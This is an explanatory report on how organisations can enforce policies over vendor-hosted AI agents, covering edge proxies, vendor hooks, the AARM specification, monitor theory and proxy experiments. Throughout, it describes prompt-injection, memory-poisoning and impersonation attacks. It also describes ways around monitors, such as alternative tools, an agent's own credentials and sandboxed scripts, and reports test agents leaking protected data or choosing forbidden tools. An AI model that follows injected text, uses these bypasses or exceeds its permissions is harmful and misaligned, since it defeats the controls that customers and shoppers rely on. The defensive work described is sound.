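# What a customer can enforce over an AI agent that runs on a vendor's platform

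## Where a vendor-hosted agent runs and which parts the customer can reach

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, while people supervise only some of the steps. Many organisations use vendor-hosted agents, which means that a software vendor supplies the model, writes at least part of the instructions and runs the whole system on its own servers. The organisation that uses the agent is the vendor's customer. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in guidance updated in October 2026, considers a business responsible for what its agent does even when a supplier provides the agent. But most of what the agent does happens on the vendor's servers, and how much the customer can check or stop depends on where each step takes place.

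### The basic concepts

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses working criteria for the 30 widely used products it documents. Among other things, a product had to work from broad goals instead of step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls unaided, and be able to change things on a computer. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't qualify. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's note on guidance from the cyber agencies of five English-speaking countries, defines agents more loosely as systems that run on language models and can interpret information, make decisions and act on their own.

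The model only produces text. To issue a refund, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in details such as the order number and amount. A surrounding program called the runtime reads the request and executes it. *Contractual Skills* (2026), a proposal for writing agents' instructions as explicit contracts, notes that an instruction can require a human's approval for a discount, but the software connecting the agent to the discount system must still enforce the rule. The vendor operates the runtime of a vendor-hosted agent, so the vendor controls what gets executed.

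Many tool calls end at an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from others. A shop's refund API might take an order number and a sum and return a confirmation or an error. The API has to establish who is asking, which *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls authentication, and what they may do, which it calls authorisation. The paper gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent's owner could paste a credit card number into its instructions and ask it to keep to the budget, but the paper recommends giving the agent permission to buy on a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit itself.

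Permission of this kind is usually an access token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. Under OAuth, the usual standard for issuing tokens, an employee clicks "allow" and the service holding the data gives the vendor's software a token for that employee's account. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), which draws on a report by the security company Nudge Security, says that data then moves directly from one cloud service to another without crossing the customer's network. It adds that the permission lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. If the agent uses the employee's own permission, the customer's logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name.

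The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by the AI company Anthropic, is a common format for connecting models to tools and data. With it, developers don't have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and tool. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 support it. In early 2025, South and colleagues found that MCP covered communication and optional access controls, but not the broader problem of proving whom an agent acts for.

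In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants a sentence in a web page, an email or a case note, and the model treats it as a command. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In 2025, security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity. Staufer and colleagues report that text on a malicious page could run as commands, and that attacks through web addresses could extract data from services the user had connected.

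### Who runs the agent

Customers get agents in three ways. In the first, the vendor builds the agent into a product the customer already uses. The vendor writes the instructions, picks the model and runs everything, and the customer switches the feature on. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions as they occur, describes ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Microsoft Copilot as running this way, with no customer access to the network paths, the runtime's code or the computers.

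The customer may instead configure an agent on a vendor's platform. *Governed By Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, lists Salesforce's Agentforce among the platforms that offer agents as a service and need little or no programming. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar product, HubSpot's Breeze, in more detail. The customer fills in fields in a template, chooses which events trigger the agent, and decides whether an action needs approval. Approval is the default, though an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without it. The platform selects the model, always one of OpenAI's. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and business user, in which neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributed. Configuring the agent does not give the customer control of the runtime, because the vendor's software applies the settings.

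Finally, the customer may run the agent on machines it owns or rents. This is easier when the agent framework's code is open, as it is for seven of the 30 products in the index. The model will often still come from an outside provider, since most agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. But the model's requests return to a runtime that the customer operates, where the customer can install a full gateway, a checkpoint that every tool call must pass before it takes effect. The same check on a vendor-hosted agent would need a vendor hook, an interface through which the vendor's platform requests a decision from the customer's policy service before running the call.

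### How common vendor-hosted agents are

Surveys tend to count agents and outside suppliers separately, so they don't give a single share for vendor-hosted agents. The closest official figures come from a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. The Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material.

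Those last two percentages cover every kind of AI, and a bank can run a bought system on its own machines, so they are at best a rough guide to where systems run. They are better evidence of dependence on vendors. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party ones.

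AI use is more common in finance than in the economy as a whole. In early May 2026, 33.9% of US finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of all US businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Larger organisations are also more likely to be scaling up agents. In a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the share of respondents who reported doing so rose from 27% to 40% in a year at organisations with revenues above $1 billion, and stayed at 22% at smaller ones (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

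Salesforce and the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 1,050 IT decision-makers at large organisations, and the results give an approximate split between bought and self-built agents. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports that about 36% worked with ready-made agents sold as online services, 34% with agents integrated in platforms and 30% with AI they had built themselves. If the figures are right, vendors' agents outnumber self-built ones by roughly two to one. Salesforce sells such agents, so the figures deserve some caution.

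### A refund in eight steps

Suppose a retailer handles complaints with an agent it has configured on a vendor's customer relationship management (CRM) platform, which stores an organisation's contacts, cases and correspondence. Because the retailer is the vendor's customer, the person complaining is called a shopper here. The retailer also runs an edge proxy, a small program that checks the vendor's traffic against policy where it meets the retailer's own systems. A shopper writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund.

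| Step | What happens | Where it happens | Does the edge proxy see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shopper's message arrives | The vendor's chat service, perhaps by way of the retailer's website | Only if the retailer routes shoppers through the proxy |
| 2 | The agent reads the case notes on this shopper | The vendor's database | No |
| 3 | The vendor calls a model with the message, the notes and the instructions | The vendor's servers or a model supplier's | No |
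| 4 | The agent looks up known faults of the coffee machine on the web | From the vendor's servers to outside websites | No |
| 5 | The agent calls the retailer's refund API | The retailer's systems | Yes |
| 6 | The agent marks the case as refunded in the CRM record | The vendor's database | No |
| 7 | The agent emails the shopper | The vendor's mailer | No |
| 8 | The vendor writes a log | The vendor's servers | No |

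The order is simplified, since in practice the runtime would call the model again between most of the other steps. The components and the use are both common, though. Eight of the 13 business platforms in the index by Staufer and colleagues act through CRM connectors and record updates. On such platforms, web access often goes through another company's search or page-reading service, which is one step further from the customer. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 60% of the organisations have agents doing customer-facing work.

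Only step 5 has to enter the retailer's systems. There the proxy receives an order number, an amount and a token, and it can refuse a refund larger than the original price. It doesn't receive the case notes or the web page that led to the request. If the page at step 4 contains a prompt injection telling the agent to refund ten times the price and email the case notes to a stranger, the proxy stops the refund. It can't stop the email, because the vendor's mailer sends it at step 7 without passing it through the proxy.

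Step 1 depends on how the chat window on the retailer's website connects to the vendor. If the window sends messages through the retailer's own server, the proxy can remove a card number before the vendor receives it. If the window connects directly to the vendor, the messages bypass the proxy.

A retailer can partly move the boundary. It could have the agent send email through the retailer's own mail API, which would bring step 7 within the proxy's reach. This works only if the vendor lets the retailer turn off the built-in mailer and the mailer stays off. Steps 2 and 6 are much harder to move because the vendor's database is what the retailer is paying for.

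### Three means of control, and when each one acts

The edge proxy holds the refund request before it takes effect, compares it with the retailer's rules, and releases or refuses it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design of this type, with a checkpoint at the tool boundary, outside the agent's reasoning. The data owner sets a limit on what any agent may do, and rules for a particular agent can only tighten that limit. Injected text may change what the agent requests, but it does not change the rules at the checkpoint.

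For the steps that never reach the proxy, the retailer has contractual controls, which are duties the vendor accepts, backed by remedies such as damages, audit or termination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, among other terms, a ban on training models with the customer's data, audit rights, adequate logging, and notice of breaches in time for the customer to meet its own legal deadline, which is 72 hours under European data protection law. The parties agree these duties before the agent acts, and the remedies apply after something has gone wrong. Similarly, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes agreed standards of conduct as prevention, and dispute resolution and cancellation periods as recovery, which it says works only at human speed. When the agent sends the email, the contract has no effect unless the vendor has built software to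 enforce it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it analysed restrict how people may use agents but provide no technical mechanism to enforce those restrictions.

The remaining means is an attestation feed, a machine-readable stream in which the vendor states what its agent did or how it is configured. A statement about configuration, such as that web access is off, can arrive before an action, so the retailer can decline to use the agent if the setting is wrong. A statement about conduct arrives after the refund has been issued or the email sent. In both cases the retailer has only the vendor's word, and Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* doubts that a customer can independently verify an agent it knows only through such claims. The vendor may also have little monitoring data to report.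 Staufer and colleagues could not establish from public documents whether many business platforms monitor individual runs at all, and 12 of the 30 products they studied offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit.

That leaves the period while the agent is running. A fast feed could alert the retailer between step 5 and step 7, but the retailer would need a stop control from the vendor to halt the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four autonomous products, including HubSpot's Breeze, had none. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. In the EY survey, 65% of organisations reported that they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Halting a vendor-hosted agent is different from revoking its access. Revoking the token for the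 refund API blocks step 5 at once, but the agent can still change records and send email from the vendor's servers.

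## What full interception would provide: the AARM specification

The retailer would need a checkpoint on every tool call, including calls that never leave the vendor's servers, to stop the refund, the email and the record change. In February 2026 Herman Errico, an independent security researcher, published a specification for such a checkpoint, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*. It describes full interception in detail, along with what a vendor would have to supply before a customer could have it. It contains no experiments, and Errico leaves it to others to measure how much the checkpoint would slow an agent.

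### What the checkpoint does

An AARM system holds each tool call before it runs, compares it with the organisation's rules and with the session so far, and returns a decision. Errico represents an action as a list of six items:

*a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*)

Here *t* is the tool, *op* the operation, *p* the parameters, *id* the identities involved, *ctx* the context of the session and *ts* the time. For the coffee machine refund, *t* is the retailer's refund API and *p* holds the order number and the amount. The identities include the person the agent acts for, the account it uses and the agent session. The context starts with the user's request, and at each step the system adds the action, its result and labels such as "contains personal data".

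The system takes context into account, so the same tool call can be allowed at one time and refused at another. Errico gives the example of an agent that is allowed to query a customer database and send email. Once the agent has read personal data, the system refuses to let it email an outside address. The system normally refuses to let an agent delete records, but can allow it if the user asked the agent to clear out their own test data. It refuses a few actions, such as deleting a production database, whatever the context.

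The specification treats the model and the software that runs it as untrusted, because the model reads text from strangers and its behaviour varies from run to run. The checkpoint, its rules and its cryptographic keys must be trustworthy. Tools are partly trusted. A checkpoint can cut a refund request to $50, but it can't prevent a faulty refund API from paying out $500.

### Four places to put it

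A protocol gateway is a server between the agent and its tools that uses the same protocol they do, such as MCP. The customer has to control the network to force the agent's traffic through the gateway. The gateway receives each call and response in structured form, and if it goes down, the calls fail. It misses direct web requests, raw database connections, local file access and shell commands. It also doesn't receive the user's original request unless another program passes it along when the session starts.

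If the customer controls the agent's code, it can instead build the checks into it. This gives the checks the most context, including the conversation, the agent's memory and whatever reasoning the framework exposes. But the checks are also easier to bypass. If a developer adds a new tool and forgets to wrap it in the checking code, calls to that tool go unchecked.

An operating-system monitor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and needs control of the host computer. It is the hardest kind of monitor to bypass because programs can't open a file or a network connection without going through the kernel. But it receives only low-level requests such as "connect to this address" and "write these bytes". The bytes are often encrypted, and the monitor can't identify them as a $400 refund. Errico therefore allows it only as a backstop to another kind of checkpoint.

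Vendor integration is the vendor hook introduced earlier. The customer controls only the policy, and the vendor's platform carries out each decision.

| | Protocol gateway | Code inside the agent | Operating-system monitor | Vendor integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer controls | Network | Agent's code | Host computer | Policy only |
| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on vendor |
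| Grasp of what an action means | High | Very high | Low | Depends on vendor |
| Session context | Limited | Full | None | Depends on vendor |
| Conforms to AARM on its own | Yes | Yes | No | If the hooks are sufficient |
| Works for agents sold as a service | No | No | No | Yes |

The ratings are Errico's own judgements, and the last row seems to conflict with advice elsewhere in the specification. According to the table, gateways don't work for agents sold as a service. Errico adds in the text that a customer can't deploy AARM at all if the vendor offers no hooks. But Errico also recommends that this customer check calls at its own APIs.

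There is no real conflict, because the table rates whether a gateway can stand between an agent and all of its tools, which it can't do with a vendor-hosted agent. A check at the customer's own API, such as the retailer's edge proxy, gives what Errico calls partial coverage. The proxy would not qualify as an AARM system, because conformance requires a record of the session's earlier actions and most of those never reach the proxy. For a company that uses ChatGPT Enterprise, Errico suggests combining vendor hooks, where they exist, with checks on the company's own APIs and a contract that requires the vendor to build conforming hooks.

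### What a vendor hook must offer

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* sets five requirements for a hook:

1. **A synchronous call before any effect.** The platform contacts the customer's policy service and waits for the answer before it runs the tool. A notice sent while the tool is already running doesn't count.
2. **Five possible decisions.** The service can allow the call, deny it, modify its parameters, make it wait for a person's approval, or defer it until more information arrives. The platform has to carry out whichever it chooses.
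3. **Sufficient context.** At a minimum, the platform sends the tool, the operation, the parameters, the user's identity and a session identifier. Conversation history, earlier actions and the data the agent has read are desirable extras.
4. **Exportable receipts.** The customer can obtain a record of each action for its own audit trail. A full AARM receipt gives the action, context, identities, decision and outcome, and carries a digital signature that an auditor can verify offline.
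5. **An option to deny on timeout.** If the policy service is slow or unreachable, the customer can choose to have the platform fail closed.

The timeout requirement is looser than the rest of the specification. AARM's core rules prohibit any mode that lets actions skip policy evaluation, but a hook only has to offer denial on timeout as a setting. A customer could therefore buy a platform that meets all five requirements, leave it set to fail open, and have a deployment that does not conform.

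The specification is also ambiguous about whether the hook must run before reads. One sentence requires it before any tool execution that has side effects, and the next describes a callback before each tool invocation. Looking up a case note changes nothing in the database, so a vendor could leave out lookups and still claim to meet the narrower wording. The customer then couldn't enforce any rule about what an agent may do after it has read something.

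Even a complete hook leaves enforcement with the vendor. The customer has to trust that the vendor has put the hook on every path to a tool, which Errico calls a significant assumption that the other three designs don't need. Hooks also have no common technical format yet, so each vendor can build its own kind, as Microsoft has done in Copilot Studio. Errico hopes a published standard will help customers ask for hooks, since vendors have little reason to build them unasked.

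Each hook call adds delay. Errico estimates that a fixed rule takes under a millisecond to evaluate, while comparing an action with the user's original request using a language model's numerical representations could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) measured the delay when cloud software asked an approval service for permission immediately before each file upload. 95% of requests cleared within 25 milliseconds when uploads ran one at a time, and within 334 milliseconds when up to 32 ran at once. A chat agent that answers in seconds could probably tolerate this delay, though a hook call from a vendor's network to a customer's would add some travel time.

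### Which policies a monitor can enforce

The theory of what a checkpoint can and can't enforce is much older than AI agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can't look into the future, and it can't compare the current run with other runs that might have happened. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, meaning policies under which some definite bad thing never happens. In formal terms, a set *P* of permitted runs is a safety property if every run σ outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

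if σ ∉ *P*, there is some *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every τ

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ and τ is any continuation.

One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything, and moves at the first read to "file read", where it refuses every send. If the policy is instead that nobody waits forever for a service, the monitor can never declare a violation, because the service might still arrive however long someone has waited.

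A monitor also can't directly prevent a flow of information. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't reveal that. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as "no sending after reading", which also blocks some harmless messages.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. For example, a service may be required to answer every request within an hour. Missing the deadline is a definite bad event, but it happens when the hour runs out, and a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Schneider had noticed this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) built it into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent, called controllable, and those it can only observe.

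Two examples from the paper show the difference. A policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failure is enforceable. The monitor can't control the failure or the clock, but it observes both and can block the login. A policy that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units is not enforceable, because the violation occurs when the time runs out and the monitor can't stop the clock.

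Schneider's condition requires every run that breaks the policy to have a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The general condition adds that this beginning must not end in an action the monitor can only observe. A monitor enforces a policy if it stops every run that breaks the policy and no run that complies. Basin and colleagues proved that a policy is enforceable in this sense exactly when it meets the general condition, it permits a run in which nothing has happened yet, and a computer can always decide whether a finite run is the beginning of a permitted one.

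Their model assumes that the monitor can at least observe every action. A customer whose agent runs on a vendor's platform can't, and so needs a third category for events the customer never sees. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, includes this limit by allowing a safeguard to suppress only events that the system controls and to base its decision only on information the safeguard observes.

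A monitor must therefore make the same decision in any two situations that look identical to it. If the agent has read a secret in only one of them, the monitor will either let a forbidden message through or block a legitimate one. So a policy is enforceable only if the monitor can detect each violation at an event it can block, using only what it has observed so far.

A customer may be able to observe an event but not stop it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a design for connecting different monitors to agent systems, notes that the internal steps of remote agents stay beyond control even when related events are visible. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a rule is a good candidate for enforcement during a run if the event it governs can be observed before it happens, the rule gives a clear enough answer, the organisation can tolerate the interruption,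 and a later review would come too late.

### Two rules for the refund agent

Now suppose the broken coffee machine scalded the shopper, who has sent the retailer a doctor's note. The note is stored with the case in the vendor's CRM database. The retailer wants two rules. The agent may not issue a refund above $500 without a manager's approval, and it may not send an outside email after reading a medical note. An outside email is one sent to anyone other than the retailer's staff and the shopper concerned.

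| Arrangement | No refund above $500 without approval | No outside email after reading a medical note |
|---|---|---|
| Edge proxy | Enforceable if the retailer holds the approval record | Not enforceable |
| Attestation feed alone | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |
| Edge proxy and feed | Enforceable, with approvals on the vendor's platform taken on trust | Enforceable only if email goes through the retailer and the feed reports reads in time |
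| Vendor hook | Enforceable if the hook covers refunds and the approval is verifiable | Enforceable if the hook covers reads and emails and the policy service can identify medical notes |
| Full gateway | Enforceable on every route through the gateway | Enforceable on every route through the gateway |

An edge proxy is well suited to enforcing the refund rule because it can block the refund request, which contains the amount. The proxy must also verify the approval. If managers approve refunds in the retailer's own system, the proxy can look up the record. If they click a button on the vendor's platform, the click doesn't pass through the proxy, and a field in the request marked "approved" is only as reliable as the software that filled it in. If the model fills it in, an injected instruction could cause it to mark an unapproved refund as approved.

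A signed approval for one exact action would solve this. In the design that Wang tested, an approval service signs a short-lived pass that names the action, and a gate checks that the final request still matches the pass before marking it as used. With a pass for a $600 refund on one order, an agent could not obtain $900 or refund a different order. However, the gate needs a single record of used passes. Wang notes that two separate regional databases could each accept a copy of the same pass.

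The retailer also has to word the rule carefully. As it stands, two $300 refunds on the same order comply. The proxy can prevent this by adding up earlier refunds for each order, since they all passed through it.

An attestation feed reports a refund too late to stop it. But if the feed reports a manager's click before the refund request arrives, the proxy can take the click into account, provided the retailer trusts the vendor's report.

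The email rule is much harder for the proxy to enforce. The read and the email both happen on the vendor's servers, so they are in the unseen category. A feed makes both visible but provides no way to stop them. If the retailer could route all of the agent's email through its own mail API, the proxy could stop the email but would still have no information about the note. It would then have to block all outside email, including harmless messages such as a question to the manufacturer about the fault.

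Adding the feed to that arrangement makes the rule enforceable if the report of the read reaches the proxy before the email does. To ensure that order, the proxy could hold each outside email until the feed has caught up. The feed would then have to show that no earlier events are missing, for instance by numbering its events.

A vendor hook lets the retailer stop the email wherever the mailer runs. Tracking the read is more complicated. Some platforms may put the case notes into the model's input automatically, possibly without a tool call for the hook to report. A hook that runs before a lookup can pass on the record's number but not its contents, so the retailer would need labels on the records or a report of what the lookup returned. Where nothing classifies the data, AARM's rules require the system to treat it as the most sensitive kind. The retailer would then block outside email after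 every lookup of case notes, which is safe but stricter than the rule it wanted.

A full gateway receives both the lookup and its result. It can recognise the doctor's note from a label or a pattern in the text, move into Schneider's "file read" state, and block outside email for the rest of the session.

Rules of this kind have some experimental support. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a checkpoint that remembers a session's earlier actions and refuses prohibited combinations. The test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and consumer tasks, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four task areas. The completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the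 other. The paper's proof that prohibited combinations can't occur assumes that the list of them is complete and that the checkpoint admits one action at a time. If it admitted several at once, a read and a send that arrived together could both pass before the checkpoint recorded either.

### What a full gateway still misses

The table's entries for a full gateway hold only for routes that pass through it. Schneider's theory depends on complete mediation, a computer security principle from the 1970s that requires every action to be checked before it reaches its target. The policy against sending after reading works only if the monitor's definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some of these might be buried deep in the system.

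Agents have many such routes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes a gate for agents' actions, lists the families of side effects that a deployment has to cover, including files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories, software packages and the delegation of work to other agents. For each family, it includes a check that the obvious bypass is blocked, such as using a different network client to avoid the policy. Its guarantee doesn't cover any route that a deployment leaves open.

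An agent may also be able to get the same result through two tools with different checks. In the refund example, the agent might be unable to refund $600 but able to issue a $600 voucher. *Metis* (2026), another design for checking tool calls, concludes that a gate must report which paths to an effect it covers.

*Governed MCP* (2026) shows what such a report could look like. Its test program listed all 59 direct paths from the agent to the rest of one experimental system and found that 43 went through a check. According to the paper, the checked paths include every function that produces a side effect, which may be enough to prevent unauthorised changes. But the email rule also depends on detecting a read, so the retailer would want to know whether any of the other 16 paths return data.

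An agent can also bypass the gateway if it has its own credentials, such as an access token that lets it send email directly through the mail service. AARM recommends issuing narrow, short-lived credentials for each action, which limits the damage possible with any one of them. This helps only if the customer also finds and revokes the broad tokens that employees have already granted.

Code sandboxes, the closed environments where many agents run programs they have written, are harder to deal with. The gateway may receive a single tool call to run a script, which may then read files and contact websites by itself. *Kairos* (2026) describes the general problem that a monitor placed where tools start detects only the actions the agent declares. The paper's remedy requires control of the host computer, because the monitor runs there and all input and output has to pass through it. File changes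 can be held in a copy visible only to the agent until the monitor approves them, but the monitor has to decide on a web request before it is sent, since the agent needs the response.

A gateway also has no access to the agent's reasoning or stored memory. Errico gives the example of an attacker who plants a false preference in an agent's memory for copying an outside address on every email that contains financial data. In later sessions, the gateway receives an ordinary email with an extra recipient. It can refuse the address, but it can't find or remove the planted instruction. The gateway may also miss the agent's chat replies, because they are not tool calls. An agent that has read the doctor's note could repeat it to whoever is typing, and the rule about email would not apply.

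A checkpoint can fail because of timing even when it covers the route an action takes. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the action awaiting approval. Another action the agent had started in the same step went ahead, so a person who clicked "reject" could be too late to stop it. This happened 215 times in 1,200 runs with live models. Models working on more realistic customer-service tasks made their changes one after another, which avoids the problem, so it is probably rarer in everyday use.

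Khan then built an external gate that holds every action until the decision arrives, and it blocked all the failures the tests had found. Khan states that this result holds only under complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the gate. The gate also doesn't confine a malicious tool that communicates through shared files or memory. The study excluded vendor-hosted agent services because they give researchers no local runtime to examine.

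A more ambitious design would place checks inside the agent's working process as well as at its tools. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the work among five "planes". A reasoning plane decides whether an intended action is acceptable, given who delegated the task and what has happened in the session. The other four planes, which cover the network, identity, endpoints and data, enforce that decision through systems companies already have, such as firewalls and access controls. An action goes ahead only if every plane involved has carried out its part of the decision.

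The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system writes its audit record. Besides allowing or denying an action, it can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, or change, postpone or undo the action. Checking the plan would catch some attacks earlier than a gateway could. For example, an injected instruction to email the case notes to a stranger would fail at the planning stage if nobody in the chain of delegation had the authority to do that.

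Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine, which reaches decisions in a few millionths of a second, but not the whole architecture with a working agent. The design also needs access to the agent's runtime, because the policy engine can't check a plan it doesn't receive. A vendor-hosted agent plans on the vendor's servers, so the customer can use only those of the seven points that the vendor exposes.

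## What a thin proxy can check: experiments at the tool boundary

The retailer can run its edge proxy without the vendor's help. Besides the refund API, the proxy could guard any other system the agent reaches from outside, such as the order database. In 2026 researchers built and tested several proxies that work this way. Their test agents and scripts had no other way to reach the tools, so the results apply only to calls that pass through a proxy.

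### How the proxy handles one call

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* has the most detailed design and the largest test. It comes from engineers at Redpanda Data, a software company that has a fuller version of the system in production. They call the method Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), and they released a simplified prototype. When the refund agent calls the retailer's API, a proxy of this type takes six steps:

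1. It identifies the caller. In OBPE, the platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the part of the request that the agent writes. Otherwise an agent could escape the rules written for it.
2. It works out what the request means. A component called a connector translates the request into a typed action and resource, such as "refund" and "order 1182", with fields such as the amount.
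3. It applies the policy. Every call starts as denied and goes ahead only if a rule set by the data's owner permits it. The proxy can also hold a call until someone outside the agent's reach decides, and it denies the call if no decision arrives in time.
4. It narrows the request if the rules require it. For example, it can limit a search to one team's records, cap the number of results, or remove a field from an update.
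5. It forwards the request with its own credential for the system behind it. The agent never holds that credential, so it can't use it to go around the proxy.
6. It filters the reply. It drops records and fields the agent may not have, masks items such as passwords in the remaining text, and passes on the rest. After a denial, the agent receives only a generic failure message that doesn't reveal the rule.

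The first step is less certain with a vendor-hosted agent, because the vendor's platform attaches the identity. If the vendor uses one access token for all the retailer's agents, the proxy can verify that a request came from the vendor's platform but not which agent sent it. The retailer would then have to give the refund agent and, say, a marketing agent the same permissions.

The second step became a little easier in July 2026 with a new version of MCP. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each request's headers now carry the operation, the tool's name and the caller's authorisation, so a proxy can act on them without reading the body. Google, which helped design the change, says a server rejects any request whose headers don't match its body. But these headers identify only the tool, so the connector still has to find the amount to enforce a limit on refunds.

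The filtering step is especially useful with a vendor-hosted agent, because the retailer can only keep a shopper's home address from reaching the vendor's servers. It can't stop the agent from putting the address in an email once it is there.

### Rules in the prompt and rules at the proxy

The Redpanda engineers tested how much a proxy adds to clear instructions. They gave agents 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which organisations use to track work and support requests. Under the policy, the proxy was supposed to let five calls through unchanged, trim 54, hold two and refuse ten.

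Each task ran three times in each of 17 combinations of model and set-up, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. One set of agents had six data-handling rules in the prompt, and another had the same prompt plus the proxy. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

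| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

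The instructions mostly changed the agents' final responses. Agents still fetched protected data about as often as before, but they repeated it less. That might be acceptable if the agent ran on the retailer's own machines, but when a vendor hosts the agent, fetching the data already sends it outside the retailer's systems.

Some scenarios had many more tasks than others. When the engineers gave each scenario equal weight, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. They found a fault in the mock systems that affected 116 trials. Excluding those trials lowered the estimate slightly, to 40.5 points.

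The proxy also prevented most failures when the attacker adapted. In 20 of the tasks, another model kept rewording its requests in response to the agent's replies, for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the proxy. However, this attacker had no information about how the proxy worked and didn't attack the connector.

Filtering the replies accounted for much of the benefit. On Claude Sonnet, a proxy that could only refuse calls, narrow searches and drop whole records prevented failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, masking whole values and blocking certain updates raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets within ordinary text raised it to 100%. In an alternative design, a second model reviewed the agent's messages, but only after the agent had obtained the data or made the change. That design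 had a failure rate of 58.6%.

The drop in completed work, from 79.1% to 60.9%, is harder to interpret because some tasks asked for things the policy forbade. Agents could not complete any of the twelve tasks that the proxy was meant to refuse or hold. On the 54 tasks that needed trimming, they still did what the user asked 71.7% of the time. Only five tasks were unrestricted, which is too few to show how often a proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

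### Hiding tools from the agent

A proxy can also act before the agent has chosen a tool. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built one that filters the list of tools an MCP server offers. An analytics agent that asks for the list receives only analytics tools. The proxy checks permission again when a call arrives, in case the agent names a tool that wasn't on its list.

Uppala tested this with a registry of 507 tools and 200 tasks designed to get a model to use a forbidden tool. In one task, a user writing to an analytics agent claims to be the chief financial officer and orders an urgent $5,000 refund. Without instructions, the three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. A prompt that listed every permitted tool and banned the rest reduced the rate to 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

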